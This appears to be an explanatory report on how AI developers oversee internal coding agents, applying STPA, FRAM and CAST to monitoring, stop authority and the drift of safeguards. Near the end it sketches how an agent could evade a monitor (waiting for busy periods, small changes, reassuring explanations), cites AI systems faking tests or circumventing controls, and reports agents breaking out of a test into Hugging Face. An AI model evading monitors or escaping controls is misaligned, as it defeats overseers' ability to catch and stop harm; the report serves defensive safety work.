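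The last pattern is that the authority to expand a model's use is clearer than the authority to restrict it. A senior safety officer can authorise temporary internal use before a full audit is complete. The companies also claim some ability to pause or restrict a model they lose confidence in, or to fall back on a weaker but more trusted one, but the researchers could not find who holds that authority. If the officer approved a model and monitors later caught it evading its restrictions, an outsider could not tell who would have to withdraw it.

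This asymmetry is smaller than it first appears, because another row of the model gives the same officer power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment, which presumably includes withdrawing a model. The public record still doesn't identify who must act when confidence falls, or what feedback would prompt them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. A company-wide commitment like this shows outsiders what the company intends, but it doesn't establish who inside must give the order or what feedback should trigger it.

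### Turning gaps into disclosure requests

A company may have controls that it does not publish, including an owner for each of these tasks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause applied to a training run, not a model in use, but it shows that somebody had the authority to stop important work. Carlucci and colleagues limit their findings to published governance.

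The opposite mistake is to assume that a documented control works. Anthropic describes how staff follow up incidents, but says it did not evaluate how well these investigations catch misaligned models.

A composite developer is treated as having a control if any one company describes it, so the composite may be better documented than any real company. It may also combine a power at one company with a gap at another. An outsider examining a real developer should use only that developer's documents.

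Each requirement with an open verdict becomes a specific request, which the company can answer by disclosing the missing element or explaining why its structure works without it. "Which role can withdraw a model from internal use at night?" is harder to answer vaguely than a request for "more transparency about governance", which the company could satisfy by publishing another page of principles.

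### Public totals and confidential data

Companies can usually publish roles and lines of authority in full, but a list of the activities that escape monitoring could help an attacker or the monitored model itself. For data on how the controls perform, Carlucci and colleagues propose two tiers of disclosure. Companies would publish totals in regular safety reports and give the full data in confidence to an auditor, which could be a national AI safety institute or a contracted third party.

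The table applies the proposal to four of the doubts. The wording of the requests is illustrative.

| Doubt | Request | Public answer | Auditor's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody named to report incidents | Who files the report, and who stands in for them? | Roles and procedure | Log of incidents and reporting times |
| No owner for the list of permitted commands | Who approves additions and reviews the whole list? | Role, date of last review, number and age of exceptions | The list and every exception |
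| Nobody named to withdraw a model in use | Who may do it, on what evidence and how fast? | Role and general triggers | Records of past alerts, decisions and delays |
| Gaps in monitoring | Which agent activity goes unmonitored? | Share of activity covered | Location of each gap |

Totals can mislead even when they are accurate. OpenAI reports that it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. In Carlucci and colleagues' reconstruction, the unmonitored remainder is concentrated in bespoke or local set-ups. If staff ran their riskiest experiments there, the 99.9% figure would be falsely reassuring. An auditor with the full data could notice this, but the public would have to trust the auditor's competence and independence. A workable auditing scheme would have to specify what the auditor may publish and who must respond to a bad finding.

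### Whether newer frameworks have closed the gaps

Carlucci and colleagues used version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026. Anthropic has revised it four times since, most recently in July. None of the five changes in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) assigns a missing control to a named role. However, checking the whole policy against the three patterns gives a more mixed result.

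The policy does name owners for the assessment of catastrophic risk. Internal experts draft a risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for implementing the policy, then approve it and decide on any resulting plans for development or deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already create. The changelog does not list this procedure among the changes since version 3.0, so the study's claim that nobody is named was probably already too broad in Anthropic's case.

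The policy does not assign anyone to produce the quarterly summaries or incident reports that California requires. Anthropic covers legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents, and an analyst would have to read those before concluding that this gap is open. The same applies to OpenAI, which published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 explaining how its practices align with Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). Carlucci and colleagues do not list that framework among their sources.

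Under Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the main document, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The framework doesn't specify who may change the rules underneath, such as lists of permitted commands. Anthropic promises to report noteworthy changes in its safeguards every three to six months. These reports would give some feedback on accumulated changes if the people writing them notice when many small changes add up to a large one.

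The policy still has clearer controls for expanding a model's use than for reducing it. In April, Anthropic added wording confirming that it can pause development whenever it thinks fit, and described this as a clarification of what was already true. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions, but the policy does not assign anyone to pull back a model already in use or define what would trigger a pullback.

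Anthropic's arrangements for outside review resemble the two-tier proposal. Version 3.4 requires the company to disclose each redaction in a public risk report and try to give a brief reason. Outside reviewers receive a copy redacted only where necessary to comply with the law or protect the company's legal rights. They can publish their criticisms but not confidential information. But a full review is compulsory only if both the report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. The trust can also request one.

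These reviewers would see less than Carlucci and colleagues' auditor, because they receive the company's account of its controls, not its operational records. Their comments may also come too late to affect a decision. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report before the reviewers see it. Anthropic intends to work towards completing the outside review before the board and the trust conduct theirs.

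According to eWeek, OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. An outsider could start by checking whether the framework's passages on internal use name someone who can halt a running model and specify what information that person receives.

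## Analysing an AI developer with STPA, step by step

A company can authorise someone to halt a running model and still halt it too late. The timing depends on what that person sees, how soon they see it, and what has to happen before the model stops. STPA is a method for analysing these factors. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and use loss scenarios to explain how those actions could occur.

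This example uses a hazard from Carlucci and colleagues, in which the safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. Suppose the model is an internal coding agent, and the company designed its safeguards when the agent did short tasks while an engineer watched. A newer version now works alone for hours, but the safeguards have not changed and all still function as designed.

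### Step 1: State the losses, the hazard and the constraints

The analyst starts with the losses that the stakeholders have agreed on. Carlucci and colleagues trace this hazard to all six losses on their list but concentrate on the loss of intellectual property and the loss of human control over internal infrastructure or code.

In the handbook, a hazard consists of a system, a condition to prevent, and a link to the losses that can follow. Here the system is the company's internal use of the agent, and the condition is that the safeguards do not match what the agent can do. "Do not match" is slightly loose, because it also covers safeguards that are stricter than necessary. The constraint is clearer because it requires safeguards to match or exceed what the model can do.

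Carlucci and colleagues add two more constraints to this one. The second is to detect and correct a mismatch, and the third applies when losses have already occurred. The company must then halt the model, audit everything the model did while the safeguards were inadequate, and repair the harm. The model may not resume until someone has validated the safeguards against the abilities it has shown.

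None of these constraints prescribes a particular solution. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming one this early because analysts can then overlook better ones. A constraint such as "install a second monitor" would commit the company to a remedy before anyone knew whether monitoring was the problem.

A common mistake is to list a cause as a hazard. Here, an example would be "the activity monitor crashes". This mistake is easy to recognise because the entry names a part. The analyst can check the entry by imagining that the part works perfectly and asking whether the danger is gone. In the example the danger remains, because the monitor works but was built for a less capable agent.

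Hazards can also be too vague. "The agent operates in an unsafe way" doesn't specify which condition to prevent, so Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the word "unsafe" out of hazards. They also suggest combining hazards if the list grows beyond about seven to ten (Carlucci and colleagues have eight), because people find it hard to see what is missing from a long list.

### Step 2: Draw the control structure

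Carlucci and colleagues used a much simpler diagram for STPA than for their check of published frameworks. It has only three controllers: safety and security oversight, the software engineer, and the agent. All three ultimately affect the codebase, which is the controlled process. This follows the handbook's advice to begin with a few broad controllers and add detail later. The control actions in the table come from their study, while the feedback entries illustrate what each controller would need.

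| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety oversight | The agent | Stop the agent; replace its output with a trusted model's | Alerts about current activity; test results for the version in use; the limits of the current safeguards |
| Engineer | The agent | Instruct it by chat; change its permissions; stop it | Its replies; the code it proposes; its current permissions |
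| Agent | The codebase | Write code; run commands | Existing code; test results; error messages |

Analysts can work out what feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. In the handbook's example, an aircraft's brake computer has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it needs the speed of the wheels to detect one. Safety oversight at the AI company has to stop the agent when the safeguards cannot contain its work. It must therefore know what the agent is doing, what this version can do, and what the safeguards can handle. If the team receives activity alerts but has test results only for the previous version, analysts can see from the drawing that feedback on the current version's abilities is missing, before anyone has written a scenario.

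An arrow from a controller to a process means that the controller can send it instructions, which the process may not obey. A message can prompt a response without counting as control. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control react, but has no authority over it. Similarly, an agent's request for permission prompts the engineer to act, but the request is feedback. Leveson and Thomas reassure beginners that mislabelling an arrow rarely spoils the analysis, because a late or missing message will turn up in step 4 if it doesn't in step 3.

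Both the engineer and safety oversight can stop the agent, so whoever notices the danger first can act without going through a chain of command. But each may assume the other will act. In a sample engineering company in the handbook, four managers at the same level are supposed to coordinate projects, but none of them is responsible for doing so. Leveson and Thomas recommend recording the responsibility, authority and accountability of the controllers in an organisation. For the agent, the record should specify who must act when the engineer and safety oversight both see the same alert.

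The analyst needs to know who can change what, and on what information. Copying the organisation chart would save work, since it already exists and everyone accepts it, but it only shows who reports to whom. At many companies, the safety team and the engineers would sit in separate branches that meet only at the chief executive. The chart would have no line from the safety team to the agent, and it probably wouldn't show the agent at all.

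A control structure copied from an organisation chart is easy to spot because its boxes are departments, its lines are unlabelled or labelled "reports to", and it shows no feedback going up. To correct it, the analyst can ask who last carried out each control action and how they knew it was necessary. People who do the work should then review the drawing. Leveson and Thomas expect this to take several reviews, because each reviewer may know only part of the structure.

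### Step 3: Find the ways a stop could be unsafe

Stopping the agent can also create a hazard, even though it looks like the cautious choice. Leveson and Thomas sort unsafe control actions into four categories, which they describe as provably complete. Even if the categories are complete, an analyst can still overlook an unsafe control action in any of them.

The table applies the headings to safety oversight's power to stop the agent. "Uncovered work" means work that the current safeguards cannot contain, and T is a time limit the analyst has not yet set.

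| Heading | Unsafe control action | Constraint on safety oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not stop the agent during uncovered work | Stop the agent whenever it does uncovered work |
| Given wrongly | Stops the agent during covered work, partway through a change to shared code | Let a covered change finish, or reverse it completely |
| Given wrongly | Stops one copy of the agent while other copies continue the same uncovered work | Stop every copy doing that work |
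| Too early | Stops the agent during a covered repair to a live service, before an engineer is ready to take over | Hand over the repair first |
| Too late | Stops the agent more than T minutes after uncovered work begins | Stop it within T minutes |
| Out of order | Stops the agent only after engineers have begun reversing its changes | Stop it before anyone reverses its changes |
| Stopped too soon | Lifts the stop before anyone has strengthened the safeguards or cut the agent's permissions | Keep the stop in force until the mismatch has gone |
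| Applied too long | Keeps the stop in force after the safeguards are adequate, while a half-finished change to a live service waits | Lift the stop or reassign the change |

The last heading applies only to actions with a duration. Carlucci and colleagues leave it blank for this control action, which they call "Kill Instance", presumably because ending one running copy of a model is a single act. At a real company, stopping the agent would usually include keeping it stopped until someone allows a restart. The analyst can treat that hold as part of the stop, as in the table, or analyse "restart the agent" as a separate action that someone may take too early or too late. Leveson and Thomas show that both approaches cover the same problems.

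In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) expect errors of timing and duration to be particularly hard to overcome when an AI system works faster than the people who control it. The rest of the analysis therefore follows the entry for a late stop.

A complete entry names the controller, the type of error, the control action, the context that makes the action unsafe, and the hazard it leads to. A common mistake is to put the result where the context belongs. Carlucci and colleagues come close to this in their entry for a late stop, in which safety oversight gives the command too late, after the model has already produced dangerous or harmful outputs. Someone on duty could not use this as a deadline, because they would learn they were late only after the harm had happened. They could use a limit of T minutes from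 the start of uncovered work. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD", for "to be determined", until engineers can supply the number.

Analysts also put the controller's belief in the context, as in "does not stop the agent because it thinks the work is harmless". The belief is one possible cause, so it belongs in step 4. Including it here would narrow the search to that cause, when the team might instead know about the danger but lack the authority to act.

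Another mistake is to leave out an entry because a safeguard would catch the problem. Leveson and Thomas reject this reasoning in general because a safeguard may not work in the worst case. In this example it would also be circular, because the analysis is meant to find out what happens when the safeguards are inadequate.

Every entry must lead to a hazard, so checking the entries can reveal a hazard missing from step 1. Carlucci and colleagues link stopping a model that is operating normally to the mismatch hazard, but the connection is hard to see because a needless stop does not make the safeguards too weak. A new hazard, that shared code is left half changed, would fit better. One of their loss scenarios describes a stop that interrupts an operation between its destructive and constructive phases, but none of their eight hazards plainly covers the result. An analyst who noticed this would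 go back and add the hazard. Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to return to earlier steps in this way.

### Step 4: Explain how the stop could come too late

For loss scenarios, Carlucci and colleagues use four classes from later guidance by John Thomas, one of the handbook's two authors:

- The controller has correct feedback but makes an unsafe decision.
- The controller makes an unsafe decision because feedback is wrong, late or missing.
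- The controller decides correctly, but the command does not reach the process or someone carries it out badly.
- The command arrives, but the process does not respond as expected.

A late stop can come about in all four ways. The scenarios below are constructed, but they follow types that Carlucci and colleagues list.

**Delay in the decision.** The monitor flags the agent's work, and the reviewer correctly concludes that someone should stop it. Company rules require a manager's approval, but the manager is in a meeting, so the agent keeps working until the meeting ends. Everyone has followed the rules, so an investigator looking for a failure would find none. The manager may also hesitate. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who recognise that they should take a system offline but are unwilling to because their organisation depends on it. If the manager's own deadline depends on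 the agent, the approval rule gives the decision to someone with more reason to wait than the reviewer has.

**Feedback can be missing or late.** The monitor examines an interaction only after the agent has finished it. The alert then joins a long queue of routine ones, and by the time the reviewer reaches it, the agent has moved on to other work. In another case, tests reveal the new version's abilities, but the results do not appear on the screen the reviewer normally uses.

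The reviewer may have a **wrong process model**. The alert arrives promptly, but the reviewer believes the agent can do no more than the previous version could, and closes the case as harmless. Barrett and colleagues describe the same mismatch, in which a controller underestimates the AI and relies on safety measures designed for a weaker system. The analyst then has to explain why the reviewer's belief was out of date. Perhaps the company sends new test results to the committee that approves models but has never told anyone to send them to safety oversight.

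The reviewer gives the stop command and the agent stops at once, but automated systems have already installed its changes on a live service. The stop worked as designed but came too late to prevent this, so the company also needs a way to reverse what the agent has done.

A poor analysis would reduce the wrong process model to "human error: the reviewer ignored the alert". Many accident reports stop there, and a reader can tell because the only remedy anyone can suggest is more training or a reminder to be careful. One of the handbook's examples shows what this conclusion can miss. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the brake pedals in a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft pitches down slightly as it comes to a halt, but the simulator did not reproduce this movement. Without that cue, the pilots braked harder and for longer. The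 university could have blamed the pilots, trained them or bought stronger pedals, but the best remedy was to change the software.

The handbook similarly traces a crew's failure to switch off a faulty brake computer to the operating procedures, which did not include switching it off in response to the fault warning. For the AI company, the analyst can keep asking why the reviewer's action made sense at the time until the answer is something the company can change.

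According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake in this step is to list single factors, such as "alert delayed", "reviewer busy" and "manager absent". The company might cope with any one of these but not with the combination, such as when a delayed alert reaches a busy reviewer just after the manager has gone home. Listing the factors separately hides such combinations and leads the analyst back to examining one failure at a time.

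An analysis can also produce too many scenarios to use. Carlucci and colleagues analysed seven control actions and found 22 ways they could be unsafe. They then used a language model to help generate about 250 loss scenarios, which proved far too specific for such a simple control structure. In a separate run, they used the model to group the scenarios into the 35 general types they published. They warn that the model's help may have skewed which scenarios they considered and that the list may be incomplete. A company could use the published types as prompts, but its own staff would have to supply the details, such as who approves a stop at night.

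### A time budget for the stop

To set T, the analyst needs to compare the time the company takes to respond with the time the agent takes to cause harm:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

Carlucci and colleagues propose a related constraint that the delay in detection and intervention must be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity". Taken literally, this compares minutes with actions per minute. The time budget avoids this mismatch because all its terms are times.

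Suppose an agent takes 12 actions a minute and detecting a problem takes 30 minutes, the review delay that OpenAI reported in March 2026. All the other numbers in this example are invented. The reviewer then takes 10 minutes to judge how serious the alert is (triage), and a manager takes 5 minutes to authorise the stop, which takes effect immediately. In those 45 minutes, the agent completes 45 × 12 = 540 actions: 360 during detection, 120 during triage and 60 during authorisation.

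The agent can take 540 actions without effective supervision. Most may be harmless, such as opening a file, but a single one could cause damage. Suppose that in the worst case the agent's changes reach a live service 20 minutes after uncovered work begins. T must then be less than 20 minutes, but the company's response takes more than twice as long.

Each loss scenario suggests a requirement that changes a particular term of the budget. The table shows the effect of each requirement separately, then of the first three together.

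| Requirement | Scenario it addresses | Term it changes | Total response | Actions before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45 minutes | 540 |
| The reviewer on duty may stop the agent without approval | Delay in the decision | Authorisation, from 5 minutes to 0 | 40 minutes | 480 |
| Each alert shows the agent's version, its latest test results and the limits of the safeguards | Wrong process model | Triage, from 10 minutes to 4 | 39 minutes | 468 |
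| Serious alerts reach the reviewer while the agent is still working | Late feedback | Detection, from 30 minutes to 2 | 17 minutes | 204 |
| All three of these | All three of these | Detection, triage and authorisation | 6 minutes | 72 |
| The agent works at a quarter of its speed until someone has validated the safeguards | A stop that no longer helps | Time to harm | 45 minutes | 135 |

Of the three requirements that speed up the response, only faster detection meets the 20-minute limit by itself. Even if the company abolished both triage and authorisation, it would still need 30 minutes. The approval rule accounts for only a ninth of the delay in this example, though managers might well begin with it because they can change it in an afternoon. Faster detection alone leaves a margin of 3 minutes, which one slow approval could use up, so the company would still have reason to change the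 approval rule.

Slowing the agent down gives the company longer to respond if the harm depends on the agent completing a certain number of actions. At full speed, the agent completes 240 actions in the 20 minutes before harm. At a quarter of that speed, they take 80 minutes, so a 45-minute response is fast enough. Slowing the agent doesn't help if the harm depends on a fixed timetable, such as an automatic installation every 20 minutes. In that case, the company could hold the agent's changes for an hour before they take effect. Carlucci and colleagues propose both measures for when oversight cannot keep up.

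The calculation depends on several assumptions that a company would have to check, including when the 30-minute delay starts. Carlucci and colleagues describe it as running from the end of an interaction, so the total of 45 minutes holds only if the uncovered work comes at the end of a short interaction and the agent goes straight on to the next. If uncovered work begins at the start of a two-hour interaction, the agent completes 1,440 actions before the monitor has anything to review. Speeding up the later stages would not reduce that number.

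The budget also assumes that the reviewer reaches the right conclusion. A reviewer with a wrong process model may close the case without ever ordering the stop. Better information in the alert helps prevent this, which matters more than the six minutes it saves in the table. Average response times can also mislead, because a team that usually responds within 17 minutes may take an hour on a public holiday. STPA deals with the worst case, so the analyst should use the longest response time the company is prepared to defend.

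If reviewers stop the agent faster by acting on less evidence, they will also interrupt more harmless work, and some of those stops will leave code half changed. Carlucci and colleagues include a scenario in which false alarms erode trust, making people less likely to give or follow later commands. One compromise is to let the reviewer pause the agent immediately and require approval only for the more disruptive step of ending the task for good. This takes authorisation out of the time budget for pausing the agent.

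Some requirements concern who decides and do not shorten any term. In the handbook's organisational examples, an authority independent of the project manager makes technical decisions, and disputes between the two go to someone above both. Likewise, the person who authorises a stop at the AI company should not be the one whose deadline depends on the agent.

Some kinds of work may cause harm faster than any human can respond. Barrett and colleagues point out that a controller who can't react in time has to act on predictions, and that people may predict a fast and complex AI system poorly. The company then has to rely on the constraint that prevents the mismatch, which means testing each new version before internal use and withholding permission for work that the company's safeguards can't contain.

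Leveson and Thomas recommend recording which scenario each requirement addresses, and tracing that scenario back through the unsafe control action and the hazard to the losses. The company can then rank requirements by the losses they protect against. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings because they had no incident histories or figures on how much work reviewers handle. The record also shows what to revisit after a change. If a new version of the agent works twice as fast, the company can go directly to the time to harm and every requirement that depends on it.

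The same requirements can serve as tests. A company could send a harmless practice alert through the whole process at three in the morning, time each stage until the agent stops, and replace the assumed times in the budget with the measured ones.

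## Finding how safeguards wear down in ordinary use

A company that stops its AI agent in time during a practice alert today might be too slow a year from now, even if nothing breaks. By then reviewers may have more alerts to read, and managers may have granted a few more exceptions, each for a sensible reason. Safety researchers call this gradual loss of safety margin "drift". The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) helps analysts trace how drift could happen in a well-designed control structure.

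### Why work moves towards the boundary of safety

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, traces the accident to separate decisions made at different times by people who were each trying to be cost-effective. A shipyard had added equipment, truck companies routinely carried excess loads, and passenger managers allowed too many passengers on board, which made the ship less stable. Operations managers transferred it to Zeebrugge and put the crew under time pressure, and the docking procedure changed. Nobody could see how these decisions combined, because the strength of any defence depended on what other departments had decided. Rasmussen finds the same "systematic migration of organisational behaviour toward accident" at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl.

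Jens Rasmussen pictures work as taking place inside three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Management's demand for efficiency pushes work away from economic failure, and people's preference for less effort pushes it away from overload. Both push it towards unsafe performance. Staff move in that direction through small experiments with quicker ways of working, most of which do no harm. Safety campaigns push the other way, but the pressures they oppose act every day. Staff also feel rising costs and long hours directly, but may discover the safety boundary only by crossing it.

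The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why people stop noticing that safeguards are wearing down. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Earlier flights had come back with damaged seals, and each safe return made the damage easier to accept. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Carlucci and colleagues describe the same process in a loss scenario for AI developers, in which a reviewer sees many worrying alerts that turn out to be harmless and becomes slow to respond to a real one. Kroll and colleagues add that organisations undervalue maintenance, including the discipline of following procedures that seem unnecessary.

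If the average code review gets 3% shorter each month, probably nobody will object to any single month's change. But after two years, reviews will take less than half as long as they did at first.

### Tracing ordinary variation with FRAM

In physics, small vibrations that coincide can add up to a large one, which is called resonance. FRAM applies the idea to work. An analyst takes these steps:

1. List the activities, naming each with a verb. For an internal coding agent, Carlucci and colleagues list six: developing software with the agent, generating and running code, integrating changes into the codebase, monitoring the agent, providing infrastructure, and setting policies.
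2. Describe each activity by up to six aspects, shown in the table below.
3. Draw a link wherever the output of one activity is an aspect of another.
4. Describe how each output ordinarily varies, both in precision and in timing.
5. Ask what happens when several outputs are at the poorer end of their acceptable range at the same time.

| Aspect | Meaning | Example: integrating a change |
|---|---|---|
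| Input | What starts the activity or what it transforms | A submitted change, with the agent's explanation |
| Output | The result | Code accepted into the codebase |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The automated tests are running |
| Resource | What it uses up | Reviewers' time |
| Control | What regulates it | Review rules; the monitor's risk score |
| Time | Limits on when it happens | The release date |

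Suppose a developer in a hurry gives the agent a short instruction that doesn't mention security. The agent removes a permission check as redundant and describes this as tidying up. The monitor examines sessions only after they end, so the reviewer doesn't have its risk score yet. The reviewer reads a plausible explanation, sees that the tests pass, and approves the change. The company accepts each of these things every day, but together they remove a safeguard.

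Integration is the critical activity in Carlucci and colleagues' model because reviewers have to combine four sources in one decision: the developer's submission, the agent's code and explanation, the company's rules, and the monitor's score. The researchers left reviewers' time out of their table of aspects, treating it as always available, but an analyst should include it because their account of drift depends on that time being scarce. The researchers also had to depart from FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little, since an agent's output varies as much as a person's and arrives at machine speed.

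### Four ways an AI developer's safeguards could erode

The broadest of the four patterns Carlucci and colleagues derived is a correlated loosening of controls. A company's policies set the agent's permissions, the review rules and the monitor's alert thresholds. Over months, staff grant exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while submissions multiply. The same wish for speed and fewer false alarms motivates every adjustment, so the controls weaken together.

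As a hypothetical example, if three checks each miss 10% of faults independently, one fault in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If each check loosens until it misses 20%, 8 in 1,000 get past. If the checks also come to miss the same faults, the figure could reach 200 in 1,000, which is no better than a single check.

Replacing the model can suddenly create a mismatch between safeguards and abilities. Staff tuned the monitor to the old model's behaviour, and the company may start using the new model internally before it has finished testing that model or updated the monitor. Because this mismatch can arise on a known date, it is easier to prevent than slow drift. The company can require staff to retest the monitor before internal use begins.

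A coding agent's past work can also become the standard by which reviewers judge its new work. The agent reads the existing codebase before each task, then adds code, tests and documentation that it will read next time. After many months, a reviewer checking whether a change looks normal is comparing it largely with the agent's own work. If the agent habitually leaves out a kind of security check, its tests probably won't cover that check either. Tests that people write and the agent cannot edit would give reviewers an independent comparison.

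In the remaining pattern, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code tends to confirm that the code does what the agent intended, instead of judging it independently. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this anchoring affects even careful reviewers with plenty of time, so hiring more reviewers would not remove it. A company could measure the effect by withholding the explanation from some reviewers and comparing the faults each group finds.

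The researchers derived these patterns from how the activities depend on one another, using a language model to help suggest candidates. They dropped one pattern, in which the agent leaks data through side effects of its work, because it was unrealistic given the controls they assumed, and another because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. They had no operational data to confirm that the four they kept occur at any AI developer.

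### What happens when submissions double

The effect of volume on review is simple to calculate:

minutes per review = reviewers' hours × 60 ÷ submissions

Suppose ten reviewers each have six hours a week for reviewing, or 3,600 minutes between them. That allows 30 minutes per submission if there are 120 submissions a week, but only 15 if there are 240. If the typical submission also grows from 35 lines to 61, the time per line falls from 51 seconds to 15. The company could keep its 30-minute reviews by leaving half the submissions unreviewed, or it could pass some of the work to automated reviewers.

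The line counts come from a real software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of submissions (pull requests) merged per engineer within a year. By April 2026, monthly submissions per active developer had risen from a baseline of 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled, as in the example.

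| Share of submissions | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three submissions a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of submissions that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, in which engineers undo a merged change, fell slightly as a share of submissions.

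The stable rates are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the earlier human reviews may have been more thorough than necessary. But a merge rate can stay level while approval becomes easier to get, and the share of reverts can fall while their number grows. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while all submissions rose by a factor of 1.8. Bug fixes rose by a factor of 2.6, and without the company's issue tracker the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

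The larger safety problem is that people revert a change only after they notice a fault. Widening an agent's permissions breaks nothing and may make everyone's work easier, so nobody has a reason to undo it. Similarly, a ferry operator that counted only capsizings would have had no warning before the 1987 capsizing at Zeebrugge.

The company's turnaround times were misleading too. The time within which it finished nine in ten submissions peaked at about 66 hours, then fell because more submissions bypassed the slower reviews in which a person commented. For submissions that did receive a human comment, the figure was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

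The company was not an AI developer, and its conditions were unusually favourable, with no limits on spending on AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) provides evidence closer to AI research, from open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk, people still reviewed about 80% of submissions with no detected AI use, the same as in early 2024. But their comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the earlier rate by mid-2026, and to 36% for submissions with detected AI use. Tracking only the share of submissions reviewed would not have revealed this decline.

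*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that submissions from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones. Similarly, He and colleagues found about 9% more comments on AI-written submissions than on comparable ones by the same author in the same month. Both studies compare AI work with human work, so reviewers could still be commenting less on everything than they once did. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), by contrast, 79% of merged submissions by people working with AI received no outside review or comment.

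### Indicators to track over time

To catch drift, a company has to measure the same things regularly and compare the results with those from a fixed starting date. If it compared each month only with the last, a steady monthly decline of 3% would look negligible. Carlucci and colleagues propose the first five indicators below, and the last three extend their approach to the other patterns. The division between public totals and confidential data also suits these figures.

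| Indicator | Sign of erosion | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandbox rules | Temporary exceptions stay in force | Staff can clear the list by turning exceptions into policy |
| Delay from alert to action | It approaches the time limit for a stop | An average hides slow nights |
| Agent submissions relative to reviewers' capacity | Submissions grow faster | A count ignores the size of changes |
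| Sampled review quality | A second reviewer finds more missed faults | Reviewers take extra care if they know the sample |
| Share of agent activity monitored | It falls | It can stay high while alert thresholds loosen |
| Days from a new model's first use to a retest of the monitor | The gap lengthens | The retest may use old cases |
| Share of tests that the agent wrote | It rises | People may approve tests without reading them |
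| Faults found with and without the agent's explanation | The difference grows | Small samples vary by chance |

A small sample can be enough if the aim is only to find out whether a problem exists. Bodkin and colleagues make this calculation for audits in which staff must explain their work without AI help, and it applies equally to code reviews. If 10% of reviews are poor, 22 random checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one, because 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90. If 5% are poor, it takes 45 checks. Tracking a trend takes many more. To detect a rise from 5% to 10% by the usual statistical standards, the company would need to check more than 400 reviews in each period.

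Bodkin and colleagues warn that neither stable nor worsening indicators of human attention prove whether people understand the work. The indicators are most useful for deciding where to look more closely.

### Unobserved work and deliberate evasion

FRAM is meant to model work as people actually do it, which an analyst has to observe. Carlucci and colleagues' public sources mostly describe how work is supposed to happen, which can be very different. Rasmussen notes that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can strike by working to rule. At an AI company, a policy might require developers to approve each of an agent's actions, but Anthropic has reported that developers often approve some code changes and simple commands automatically. An analyst inside the company could sit with developers and reviewers, watch which requests they read, and ask what they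 skip before a deadline.

The method also assumes that harmful combinations arise when people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, with nobody trying to defeat the controls. Ordinary variation produces such combinations only occasionally, but an agent trying to evade the monitor could seek them out. It might wait for a busy afternoon, keep its change small and write an especially reassuring explanation. Bodkin and colleagues cite research in which AI systems faked tests or circumvented controls, so a company can't assume that its agents act in good faith. None of the four patterns requires deliberate evasion, and a FRAM analysis that found all four could still miss a pattern that does. To test whether its oversight would catch deliberate evasion, the company could direct an agent to sabotage an experiment under controlled conditions.

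## Analysing an accident after it has happened

In July 2026, AI agents defeated a company's controls without being told to. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, and intended the agents to work separately and without free access to the internet. Instead, hundreds of them cooperated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators can use CAST to find out why existing controls did not prevent a loss like this and what to change.

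Leveson published a handbook on CAST in 2019. An investigation has five parts:

1. **Gather the facts.** Investigators define the system, the loss and the hazard, then list the events in order without judging anyone. Events they cannot yet explain become questions for the later parts.
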